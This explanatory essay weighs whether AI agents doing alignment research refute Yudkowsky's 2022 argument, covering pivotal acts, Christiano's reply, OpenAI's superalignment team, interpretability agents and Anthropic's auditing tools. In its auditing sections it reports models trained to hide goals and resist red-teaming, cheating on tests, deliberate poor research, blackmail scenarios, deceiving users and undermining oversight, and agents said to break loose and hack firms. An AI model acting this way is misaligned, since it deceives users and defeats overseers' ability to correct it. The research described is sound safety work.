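# Has AI-assisted alignment research refuted the 2022 claim that weak AI systems cannot safely help?

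## What the 2022 list claimed about weak and safe AI systems

AI alignment is the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, even when a system could do otherwise without anyone noticing. Much of the field is concerned with systems that do not exist yet. An AI far more capable than people, with aims of its own, might kill everyone, leaving no chance to try again. Some alignment researchers work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no one wrote by hand. Others train models in different ways and measure how they behave.

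Until recently, people did all of this work, but AI agents now do some of it. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to work through a long task, running programs and reading the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents they call automated alignment researchers. These agents search the literature, propose a training method, train a model for about half an hour and then try to improve its score on safety tests. Well before such agents existed, people argued about whether this kind of help could ever be decisive, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the bluntest "no".

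Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI. According to *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times profile, he has spent two decades telling people that building powerful AI will end in disaster. By 2022 he was openly despairing. On 1 April he announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", according to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025). MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which he published two months later, lists 43 numbered points on why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, would kill everyone. He calls it a "poorly organized list of individual rants". The claim about weak and safe systems is spread over several of the points.

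### A low bar and a single try

Yudkowsky begins with a lower standard of success than one might expect. He would accept a powerful AGI that carries out one huge engineering task with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not require a proof of safety or an AI that shares human values exactly. He also thinks the problem is solvable in principle, and that human science could solve it given a century and unlimited retries. If we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that turn out to work, he thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

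Yudkowsky complains that humanity will have neither. In item 3, on retries, he argues that an unaligned system above some level of intelligence kills everyone, so a failure there is final. His examples of systems at that level are one smart enough to build nanotechnology, one that can get onto the internet without permission and pay a person to mix the ingredients, and one that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. He grants that mistakes below that level are survivable and that people learn from them, since developers can "gather all sorts of information beforehand from less powerful systems".

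The list allows that weak AI can be of some use, but Yudkowsky doubts how far what researchers learn from it will apply to later systems. In item 13, he expects many alignment problems to stay hidden until systems are dangerous, such as a system deliberately appearing more aligned than it is. Studying such problems early helps, he writes, to the extent that researchers foresee all of them, provoke them in the laboratory, and find solutions that still hold later. He calls this "possibly kinda hard", which is mild wording by his standards.

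### Too weak to matter or too strong to be safe

Time is short because of competition. The chips that run AI (GPUs) are widely available, and knowledge of algorithms spreads. In item 4, Yudkowsky supposes that five other developers will be able to destroy the world within two years of the leading one. Even if a careful laboratory built a harmless system, those five could still do so.

Item 5 of Yudkowsky's list describes what he has also called the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff. People keep asking him why we don't use AI only for some task that seems safe. He sometimes answers that the task requires powerful thinking that is not "passively safe". More often, he answers that doing only that task would not prevent Facebook AI Research, his example of an incautious competitor, from destroying the world six months later. A sponge, his example of a safe object, would not prevent this either.

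A passively safe system is too weak to cause a catastrophe whatever its goals, so it doesn't need to be aligned. In item 9 Yudkowsky contrasts it with a nuclear core, which stays stable only as long as people actively maintain certain features of its design. He thinks a useful AGI would be like the core. It could kill everybody or make itself more dangerous, and it would refrain because its builders had succeeded in making it refrain. If a system that strong is safe, its alignment problem has already been solved, at least by the list's modest standard.

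According to Item 6, the system must be strong enough to perform a pivotal act, meaning an act large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's usual example is "burn all GPUs". He says that he does not advocate this and that it mildly overestimates the power required. He tests clever alignment proposals by asking how they would help align a system that could shut down every GPU in the world. He says the proposed system usually turns out to be either unable to do anything so large or able to do it but not easy to align.

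In item 7, he claims that "there are no pivotal weak acts". He defines a pivotal weak act as one that an AGI weak enough to be passively safe could perform, that is big enough to stop any rival's AGI from destroying the world a year later, and that people cannot already do without waiting for AI.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons for this, and the second is stronger. The first is that nobody in his community has managed to name such an act. That is some evidence, but its strength depends on how many people searched and how imaginatively, and in item 11 he puts part of the point more modestly, saying only that no case is known. The second is that the other developers do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people who want to stop them. If those people cannot stop them today, they need a system that can do things they were not close to figuring out for themselves. It is hard to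 see how a weak system could do that. In his example, a weak system might post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, which he thinks would be cool but would not prevent or delay the end of the world.

He also tries to rule out two remaining alternatives. The first is to train a system to a safe level of ability, in a safe setting where it can practise cheaply millions of times, and then use that ability for the pivotal act. He objects in item 11 that a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would be too expensive, and that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, if only because people would notice. The system's ability would have to extend far beyond anything it had practised, and so would its alignment. The second alternative is to keep the system's skill narrow. He argues in item 8 that this would fail too, because whatever a system learns in order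 to drive red cars will also let it drive blue ones.

The other option is for a strong system to propose a plan and for people to check it before anyone acts on it. Yudkowsky argues in item 30 that such a plan is worth having only because the AI has figured out things about the world that people did not know, so people cannot trace everything the plan will do. He says an AI whose plans people can fully follow beforehand must be much weaker than humans in the domain in question, and he therefore counts a checkable, world-saving output as another pivotal weak act that does not exist.

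Yudkowsky's argument in item 30 is convincing for a plan to release nanomachines, whose effects spread through an environment nobody understands completely. It is less secure as a general principle, because finding an answer and confirming it are different tasks. A mathematician may be able to check a proof that she could not have found. An AI's output may be more like the proof or more like the nanomachines, and this has to be judged case by case.

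### The argument in steps

Put in order, the reasoning of MIRI's list runs roughly as follows.

1. From items 4, 5 and 6: several developers will become able to build an AI that destroys the world, and one of them will do so unless somebody performs a pivotal act.
2. From item 7: people cannot perform a pivotal act now, with the abilities they have.
3. From items 7 and 30: an AI that makes such an act possible must work out things that people could not.
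4. From items 7 and 9: a system with that much ability could also kill everyone or make itself more dangerous, so weakness does not keep it safe.
5. From item 11: cheap practice in a safe setting does not yield the ability without the danger, because no pivotal task permits practice of that kind.
6. From item 30: checking the output first does not remove the danger, because people lack the knowledge that makes the plan work.
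7. Conclusion: no passively safe AI can make a pivotal act possible. Whoever wants to perform one must first align a dangerous system, and by item 3 must do it without a fatal error on the first critical try.

The conclusion is hard to avoid if one accepts the premises, but the inference from what people cannot do now to what an AI must be able to work out is questionable. People may be unable to do something because nobody is clever enough, or because there are too few clever people and they are too slow. Ten thousand copies of an AI no smarter than a competent engineer, running around the clock, might finish work that the present workforce cannot, without any one copy having an idea that a person could not have had. Yudkowsky writes in item 7 as though the obstacle were always a lack of cleverness. He could answer that ten thousand engineers who never sleep are not passively safe as a group,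 whether or not each one is, and that may be right. But he would need an argument about the group, and none of the items behind these steps contains one.

### Alignment research as a special case

These items are about acts that stop other developers, not specifically about AI systems doing alignment research. A research result does not stop anyone by itself, but it could lead to a pivotal act by showing someone how to align a system strong enough to perform one. It could also make such an act unnecessary, if it gave developers a method so good and so cheap that they all adopted it. One can extend the argument to either route, though some parts of it fit better than others.

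The textbook from the future is the natural example of decisive research help. Yudkowsky estimates that whoever held it could probably have an aligned superintelligence within six months, so he cannot consistently say that research results are the wrong sort of thing to save the world. To argue that a passively safe AI could not give decisive help, he has to deny either that it could write the textbook or that people could tell the textbook from a bad one. He writes in item 38 that the field of AI safety lacks any "recognition function to distinguish real progress", and that a billion dollars would buy mostly noise. He was talking about human researchers, but the complaint applies equally to research done by AI.

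He is more specific about interpretability in item 26. If people could read a network's inner workings and found that a medium-strength system was planning to kill them, he argues, this knowledge would not enable them to build a stronger system that had no such plan. If the laboratory that made the discovery refused to run its system, a less careful laboratory would still destroy the world two years later. On this view, an AI agent that speeds up interpretability helps people detect dangerous systems but not build safe ones. This may undervalue detection, since engineers who can see a fault are usually better placed to fix it. But showing that agents are good at interpretability does not by itself contradict anything in the list.

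More researchers, human or artificial, would ease the shortage of time but not the lack of extra attempts at running a dangerous system. In item 4, Yudkowsky treats these as separate problems, and he thinks either one alone would be a terrible challenge by historical standards. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied within weeks that AI could be very useful for alignment well before it was dangerous.

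### The restatement in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky addressed alignment research directly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published in September 2025. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 11* list "Can’t we just direct AI to solve the problem for us?" among the chapter's questions. Around page 190, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a merely human-level AI could not solve the alignment problem and, if it were honest, would tell you so. They argue that an AI that could solve it would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, and that nobody should build or trust such an AI before solving alignment.

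Their immediate target was OpenAI's former "superalignment" programme. The supplement *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* describes its aim as getting AIs to do our alignment homework for us. They think this idea is now central to Anthropic's strategy too. The supplement also explains why they set the required skill so high. People who tackle the problem directly tend to conclude that they need to understand far more about intelligence and how to craft it, and scientists have made little progress on that in seventy years. An AI able to finish the job, they write, would be "smart enough to be dangerous, strategic, and deceptive".

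The book's argument has the same structure as the 2022 one, but it attributes the danger to the skill needed to understand minds rather than the power needed to stop rivals. The newer argument applies directly to automated research, but it has to assume that human-level ability is not enough, which the older one did not. That assumption is slightly at odds with Yudkowsky's earlier remark that human science could manage with a hundred years and unlimited retries. The likeliest way to reconcile the two is that human-level AIs might supply the hundred years but could not supply the retries. If so, the book's argument also depends mainly on there being only one try, and the helper's level of intelligence matters less than the dilemma suggests.

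Yudkowsky and Soares add a second argument, similar to item 30, that people cannot tell which proposed solutions are right. A developer can keep asking an AI for ideas until it offers one too complicated for the developer to find a flaw in, but a flaw may still be there. If developers do catch the system offering bad plans, perhaps by reading its thoughts, that does not give them a way to make it stop. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider the field's record poor even when all the proposers are human, nobody is trying to fool anyone, and there are years to think. Unlike the dilemma, this argument does not depend on how clever the helper is, because even a weak and well-meaning system can produce a wrong answer that nobody catches.

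MIRI's position has meanwhile moved towards politics. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky and Soares, expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. They propose a "sufficiently aggressive policy response", which governments would carry out without having to wait for a trustworthy AI. In 2022, Yudkowsky had said that the time limit would lift only if people severely halted both hardware and software progress worldwide, which he did not expect them to do.

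Yudkowsky has not become publicly more hopeful since capable agents arrived. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026; So8res is Soares's screen name), from September 2026, describes a year in which agents learned to do hours of programming unaided and some broke loose inside OpenAI and hacked other companies. In August 2026 Yudkowsky debated Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute and now chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution. They agreed to take turns stating their beliefs and to show how far they disagreed by the height of a hand. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky opened by saying that he expected the alignment of superintelligence to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

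## What would count as refuting the claim

Yudkowsky and Irving could show with their hands how strongly they disagreed, but not which experiment should change their minds. That depends on what the claim means. "Weak AI systems cannot safely help" can mean at least four things, and an experiment that refutes one may not refute the others.

### Four readings of the claim

The readings below are ordered from easiest to hardest to refute. Help is "decisive" if alignment would succeed with it and fail without it. Help can be very useful without being decisive, for example when alignment would have succeeded anyway.

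| Reading | An observation that would refute it | An observation that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Weak systems give no useful help. | Alignment researchers get clearly less done when they lose access to AI. | An AI passes a research interview, but nobody uses its ideas. |
| Weak systems give no help that people can check. | On questions with no score, reviewers reject the AI's unsound results, including ones with flaws that an organiser planted. | Reviewers find the AI's arguments convincing. |
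| Weak systems give no decisive help while they are passively safe. | A system that could not do serious harm even if it tried finds a method that people had looked for in vain, and the method keeps a far stronger system aligned. | A system that could do serious harm finds the same method and behaves well throughout. |
| No sequence of modest, safe contributions adds up to enough. | Weak systems improve the methods little by little, and those methods keep the first dangerous system aligned. | The list of useful results grows longer, but nobody knows how much work remains. |

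Yudkowsky does not claim that weak systems are useless, and that claim would no longer be plausible. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that the company's model, Claude, was writing almost all of the research code and reading most of the transcripts. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. They were judging their own company's product, but their stated willingness to lose even a tenth of their staff suggests that they found the tools useful.

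It is harder to test whether people can check the help, because reviewers may be satisfied with work that is wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) says that automated alignment research ultimately has to produce an overall assessment of whether an AI is safe. The paper's main concern is that this assessment could be catastrophically misleading even if no AI agent is trying to sabotage the work. A fair test therefore needs someone who knows the right answers and keeps them from the reviewers. For example, an organiser could plant errors in some of the AI's results and count how many the reviewers miss. This would not show whether reviewers can catch kinds of errors that the organiser hasn't thought of.

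The reading about decisive help is closest to item 7 of the list, where Yudkowsky denies that there are pivotal weak acts. Testing it requires measuring a system's weakness separately from its helpfulness. If people call a system strong because it made an important discovery, then no weak system will ever make one, and the claim is true by definition. Testers would have to turn off the system's safeguards and look at what else it can do, such as breaking into well-defended computers or deceiving its operators. A powerful system that behaves well does not refute the claim, because Yudkowsky already allows for one in item 9. Help from such a system may be excellent news about alignment, but it is not evidence that a weak system would have been enough.

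It is also hard to show that any contribution was decisive, because nobody can rerun history without it. Suppose AI agents do in a month what a team of people would have done in three years. If the team had three years, the agents saved money, but if it had only one, the same research may have made the difference between success and failure.

A sequence of modest contributions is the hardest case, even though small steps are probably easier to come by than one decisive step. People can examine a single breakthrough, but they can't tell whether many small steps add up to enough, because nobody knows how much alignment requires. Small steps may also go in the wrong direction. In item 12, Yudkowsky warns that problems at high levels of intelligence may not show up at lower ones, or may come back after a first patch has suppressed them. Many good patches for weak models could therefore be worth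 very little.

If each generation of AI helps to align the next, alignment also has to hold at every step. If it had a 97 percent chance of holding at each one, for example, it would have only a 54 percent chance of holding through twenty steps. This calculation assumes that nobody notices and repairs a failure along the way, but optimists expect people to catch and fix such failures.

Researchers cannot settle the last two readings until somebody runs a dangerous system, because only that would show for certain whether a method keeps such a system aligned. Earlier experiments can only make either reading more or less likely.

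### Christiano's answer in 2022

Paul Christiano published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* in June 2022, partly in response to Yudkowsky's list. He begins with nineteen points of agreement, including that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. He also accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks Yudkowsky often conflates this with the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then, which Christiano rejects. He describes his disagreements as "mostly stated without argument", so they are better evidence of where he and Yudkowsky differ than of who is right.

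In his fifth disagreement, Christiano calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AI systems can reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly how risky unaligned AI is, and using up "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. He writes that "no particular act needs to be pivotal" for the risk to fall greatly.

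Christiano rejects the demand to name a pivotal weak act here. If he is right, item 7 could be literally true and weak systems might still be enough, because their contributions would add up and no single one would have to stop every rival. However, he is talking about *aligned* systems, and Yudkowsky would ask who aligned them. The fifth disagreement therefore leaves open whether systems that are safe only because they are weak can make these contributions.

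Christiano addresses that in his seventh disagreement, which is about timing. He thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong about how useful AI will be for alignment and other tasks before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He expects AI systems to make small contributions by generating ideas, spotting problems with them and proposing changes well before any system can double the pace of AI research. By the time one can, he argues, AI should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly.

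He then concedes that Yudkowsky is right that this "doesn't make the problem go away", and asks why anyone should think that AIs will solve alignment if humans don't. He believes he has answered a narrower argument, that once AI begins to improve itself, it will quickly reach the lethal range before anyone can respond. He replies that AI will be accelerating alignment research over the same period.

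A hypothetical example shows how much this concession matters. If alignment would take ten more years without AI's help and dangerous AI would take five, then doubling the pace of both would cut these to five years and two and a half, and alignment would still come too late. For both to arrive at the same time, AI would have to quadruple the pace of alignment research while only doubling the pace of progress toward dangerous AI. Christiano's timing argument shows that there may be a period in which AI is helpful and not yet dangerous, but not that people can solve alignment within it. He agrees with Yudkowsky that there may not be much time between weak systems and very strong ones.

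The main crux is the order in which abilities appear. In his fourth disagreement, Christiano says that Yudkowsky seems to expect extremely fast self-improvement before AI can make superhuman contributions to other fields, including alignment research. Christiano expects AI to improve AI gradually, by doing research much like people do. They also disagree about how large projects will get done. In item 11, Yudkowsky objects that nobody can safely practise a pivotal task a million times. Christiano replies that early systems will practise smaller tasks with quicker feedback, then combine those skills in large collaborations that at first involve many humans. An AI agent's success on a half-hour experiment is therefore some evidence about the larger project on Christiano's view, but very little on Yudkowsky's. Christiano's hopes for such collaborations also rely partly on his view that people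 can check research far more easily than they can produce it.

### Two plans to have AI do the research

Leike proposed such a plan in 2022, while working on alignment at OpenAI. He borrowed the business term "minimal viable product", which means the simplest version that is good enough to use. His version was an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. Leike did not think it had to be smarter than the best human experts, because machines work faster and can try many things in parallel. For example, one could ask a model for a million ideas and keep the best. He accepted that a similar system might speed up general AI progress even more than alignment. Carlsmith later used Leike's term in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* to describe safe automation at or above the level of top human experts.

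The online discussion under *A minimal viable product for alignment* covers much of what people still argue about. One commenter listed the plan's requirements. The models must be able to do alignment research without being dangerous, and people must be able to align them well enough to get useful work out of them. The models must also arrive before anyone builds one that would be dangerous without further progress, and they must be available for long enough, or work fast enough, to produce at least about as much alignment progress as people had made up to then. That last condition is one of the few attempts to say how much progress would be enough, although matching all past progress would not be enough if the remaining problem is a hundred times larger.

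Another commenter doubted that anyone could pick out the best ideas, because training an AI to produce proposals that look promising to a reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer. A third put rough numbers on a related worry. Suppose 2^200 possible proposals would look promising and 2^100 of them are correct. A system that picked a promising proposal at random would then be right about once in 2^100 attempts, or roughly once in a million trillion trillion. More selection for looking promising would not help, because every proposal in the pool already looks promising, so something else in the system would have to steer it towards the correct ones.

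One reply in the same discussion was that the counting argument applies to human researchers too. Most of the persuasive things a person could write about alignment are also wrong, but people do not choose among them at random. The argument shows that a reviewer's approval is weak evidence when the system has learned to win approval, but not that AI research is hopeless. Leike doubted that people could reliably avoid accepting bad proposals. He pointed out that rejecting good ones matters less, since one can always make more attempts, and he put his hope in reviewers with their own AI assistance.

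OpenAI adopted a more ambitious version of the plan in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align superintelligence step by step. The team planned to train the system with help from other AIs, search its behaviour and internals for problems, and test the whole process by deliberately building misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems and promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from the same month, the host describes the plan as first making a trustworthy human-level researcher and then using it to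 solve the rest.

A footnote to the announcement says that solving the problem includes giving evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. This is a sensible requirement, since nobody should rely on a solution that experts reject. But it tests whether experts are convinced, and they could be wrong.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply with its other research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team never received anything close to its promised share of computing power, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team. Managers had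 repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

None of this refutes Leike's plan, because OpenAI never gave it the resources it was supposed to have. The team did publish one relevant experiment, in December 2023, in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But the episode counts against the plan's unstated assumption that somebody would spend enough computing power on alignment research. Even if weak systems could do enough of that research, the same chips can train and run commercial products. In their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the team's collapse to researchers' concerns about OpenAI's negligence.

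Leike took the idea to Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, he says people need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well, rather than align superintelligence directly. He argues that if humans could work out how to align superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher could too. This partly answers Christiano's question about why AIs would succeed where humans had not, though such a researcher would supply only the time that humans lacked, not the retries.

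### Evidence that both sides half expected

Suppose AI agents beat human researchers on outcome-gradable tasks, meaning research tasks whose success people can measure with a score. The alignment failures that Chen and colleagues gave their agents to work on can be scored this way, since public benchmarks already measure deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the other failures. How much should such a win sway someone who is undecided about whether weak systems suffice?

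How much an AI system's win on a scored research problem counts against the claim depends on how surprising the win would be if the claim were true, and it would not be very surprising. Yudkowsky's objections are mostly about problems where no score is available or where a failed attempt is fatal. He opens MIRI's list with AlphaZero, a program that played Go against itself and surpassed human knowledge of the game in about a day. Go has a clear winner and losing a game does no harm, so someone who starts from that example should expect machines to do well wherever a score decides the result.

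The following numbers are illustrative. Let the chance that weak systems suffice be 50 percent at the start. If they do suffice, let the chance that agents beat humans on scored tasks be 0.9, and if they do not, 0.6. Now imagine 100 equally likely worlds. Agents win in 45 of the 50 worlds where weak systems suffice and in 30 of the 50 where they do not. After a win, 45 of the 75 remaining worlds are ones where weak systems suffice, so belief rises to 60 percent. In symbols:

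0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6

With these numbers, a loss would have mattered much more than the win did. A loss happens in 5 of the worlds where weak systems suffice and in 20 of the others, so belief that weak systems suffice would have dropped to 20 percent. The optimists deserve some credit for passing a test they might have failed, but passing it raised that belief by only ten percentage points.

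Further wins by agents on similar scored tasks would not each add another ten points, because almost everyone expects them after the first. Suppose a second win has a probability of 0.95 if weak systems suffice and 0.9 if they do not. It would raise belief that they suffice from 60 percent to only about 61. A result on which the two sides' predictions differ widely would change belief far more. Suppose agents do research that has no score and reviewers catch nearly all the planted errors, and that the probability of this is 0.5 if weak systems suffice and 0.1 if they do not. That result would raise belief from 60 percent to 88.

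People are most likely to dispute the 0.6. Anyone who thinks Yudkowsky's view implied that agents would fail at scored research should use a lower number. At 0.2, the same win would raise belief from 50 percent to 82 percent. That seems too generous to the optimists, given the list's point about Go, but a reader who disagrees can work out the consequences. It is best to choose the number before seeing the result, because afterwards it is easy to misremember what one expected.

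That temptation leads to two scoring errors. Optimists make one when they count any help as a refutation. An agent that writes good code or improves a benchmark refutes the view that weak systems are useless. Yudkowsky did not hold that view, but people then say he was wrong about everything else.

Yudkowsky's defenders make the other error if they redefine "decisive" after each result. They might say that AI will have helped decisively when it finds a training method that experienced researchers missed, and then, once it finds one, say that only a new theory of intelligence counts. A stricter test is sometimes justified, for instance if the agents raised the score without fixing the problem. But then the critic should explain what was wrong with the old test and name the new one before the next experiment begins.

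## What AI systems have done in interpretability and model auditing

AI systems have helped people study other AI systems since at least 2023. They can describe what each part of a network responds to, or guess what a part does and run experiments to test the guess. They can also hold hundreds of conversations with a model in search of bad behaviour. People could in principle do this themselves, but a large model has too many parts and possible uses for a research team to cover by hand.

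### From labelling neurons to testing hypotheses

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. A neuron is a unit that responds strongly to some text and weakly to the rest. GPT-4 first read passages marked with one neuron's responses and wrote a short explanation, for example that the neuron responds to words about films. It then used only that explanation to predict how the neuron would respond to each word of a passage. A program scored the predictions against the real responses, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Researchers can score an explanation this way without knowing the right one in advance, because a good explanation should predict what the neuron does.

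Most of the explanations scored poorly. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were not very interesting. Humans wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. Even a high score meant only that an explanation fitted a pattern in the text, not that it explained how the network produced the neuron's response or what it used the response for. OpenAI thought such methods needed much more improvement before they could reveal something like dishonesty.

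Researchers now often label features instead of neurons, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. They get the features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the first one's activity into separate patterns. They have also begun to let the AI choose the experiments. In 2024 Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues at MIT built MAIA, an agent that studied image-recognition models by editing images and watching how a neuron's response changed. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, credit this work with showing that an agent can design experiments and use the results to refine its hypotheses. (Rott Shaham is one of them.)

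Agents built on newer language models have since replaced both. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that proposes competing explanations of a feature and writes prompts to test them. Its explanations were better than those a model gives after a single pass over the data, which is roughly how GPT-4 produced its explanations in 2023.

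Haklay and colleagues are less sure that the experiments help. They took six published analyses of circuits, groups of components that together perform a task, and checked whether an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 would reach the same conclusions as the human experts. In one task, a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". People gave the agent the task and the list of components, and it studied each component separately. In each round it proposed three to five hypotheses and tested them, for example by replacing the component's output with its output on a different sentence. GPT-5 judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones.

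The agent came fairly close to the experts, but so did a simpler system that read one fixed batch of results and answered straight away. Claude had also memorised at least one of the published analyses and could guess others from superficial cues. The experts were sometimes wrong too. They had described one component as attending to the word just before the current one, but when Haklay and colleagues ran it on 150 ordinary texts, that word got the most attention only 42 percent of the time. An agent that disagrees with the published answer may therefore be correct. All six analyses were of small, older models, so this work did not help anyone check a model before release.

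The most ambitious interpretability agents so far had no published answer to copy. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 that propose a hypothesis about how models work, run the experiments, check the results and revise. People choose the topic and the criteria for success, and can step in at any stage.

One of the system's findings concerns subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentions the trait. Human researchers had already discovered this effect. The agents trained a "teacher" model to give unsafe advice about chemistry laboratories, kept only the answers that a separate AI filter judged safe, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those. The copy then gave unsafe answers to 48.6 percent of laboratory safety questions, compared with 20.3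 percent for the original model. A copy trained on safe answers from an ordinary teacher gave unsafe answers only 18.3 percent of the time, so training on laboratory questions alone did not cause the increase.

In a second experiment, the agents trained an image generator to prefer bananas, removed every banana picture from its output, and trained a fresh copy on the rest, which were mostly pictures of apples. Asked for its favourite fruit, the copy drew a banana 25.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.1 percent for a copy with an ordinary teacher. Because it is easy to see whether a picture contains a banana, this result makes it less likely that the earlier effect came from subtly unsafe answers the filter had missed. If the effect holds more widely, developers who train a new model on an older one's output cannot rely on filtering out the bad examples, at least when both models start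 from the same base model.

The agents also studied how a small model separates facts from other people's beliefs. A model told that James thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles should still answer that it is in New Jersey when asked where the final is. Disabling one component cut the model's accuracy about James's belief from 86 to 34 percent. Disabling a different group of components cut its accuracy about the facts from 78 to 21 percent, while its accuracy about James's belief rose to 100 percent. This is good evidence that different parts of the model do the two jobs, and it comes from an intervention rather than from someone's opinion of the explanation. Wang and colleagues ran these experiments on openly available models, not as part of a developer's safety checks.

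### Auditing agents and the hidden-goal test

An alignment audit is a search for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model, usually before its release. Auditors seldom know whether there is anything to find, so researchers test them on models with planted flaws.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built the best-known test of this kind in early 2025. It involves a reward model, a program that scores answers during training as a stand-in for human ratings. As Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Marks's team first trained a model on fake documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 things that reward models supposedly like, such as chocolate in recipes. The team then trained the model to act on these supposed preferences and to hide that it was doing so. An auditor wins by discovering the one goal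 behind the model's dozens of odd habits, which is to please the reward model. Three of the four human teams that tried succeeded.

In July 2025 Anthropic gave the same test to an AI agent. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes this investigator agent and two others.

| Agent | What people supplied | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | The model, its training data and interpretability tools | Questioned the model, searched the data and looked inside the network | Found the hidden goal in 13 percent of attempts, or 42 percent when many agents pooled their findings |
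| Evaluation builder | A description of the behaviour to test for | Designed, programmed and ran a test for it | Told models with the planted behaviour from models without it in 88 percent of runs |
| Red-teamer | Human review of the many suspicious conversations it produced | Held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours |

Single investigator agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many and had another agent combine their findings. Ten independent attempts with a 13 percent chance of success each would include at least one success about 75 percent of the time, but the extra attempts only help if the combining agent can tell the successes from the failures. Anthropic had also used the hidden-goal model while developing the investigator, so the investigator may do worse on a model its developers have never seen.

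Which behaviours the agents missed may matter more than how many they found. A commenter pointed out that the missed behaviours included cheating on programming tests and deliberately doing poor research, which the commenter considered among the most dangerous on the list.

Anthropic also used the agents on real models. The red-teamer helped audit Claude 4 before its release and found that some conversations tended to drift into what Anthropic called "spiritual bliss". The evaluation builder wrote several tests that Anthropic used for later models.

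It is easy to make the hidden-goal test more difficult. Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt it with an openly available model and trained the model to resist a red-teaming agent's questions. The model then almost never revealed its goal to that agent, even when the agent already knew the goal. More surprisingly, two other ways of drawing out the goal also stopped working, although the training had not covered them.

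### How Petri works and what it found

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that lets other researchers run audits of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Petri*, a person writes a "seed instruction", a short description of something to test, such as whether a model would resort to blackmail to protect its goals. An AI auditor then invents a scenario and plays everyone and everything in it except the model under test. For example, it might play a company's staff and make up their emails. If an approach fails, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another.

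Afterwards an AI judge reads the whole conversation, including the abandoned branches, and scores it for deception, sycophancy and other faults. The judge uses 19 scales, according to *Core concepts*, a page of Petri's documentation. People then read the conversations with the most worrying scores. They still decide what to test and what the results mean, but they no longer have to build each scenario by hand or read every transcript.

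Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions and reported that models deceived users, undermined oversight and cooperated with people who wanted to misuse them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for misaligned behaviour, about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 was roughly level with it, while GPT-4o and two Gemini models scored above 0.4. These rankings deserve some caution because Anthropic made both the test and the top-ranked model, and Sonnet 4.5 often speculated that it was being tested.

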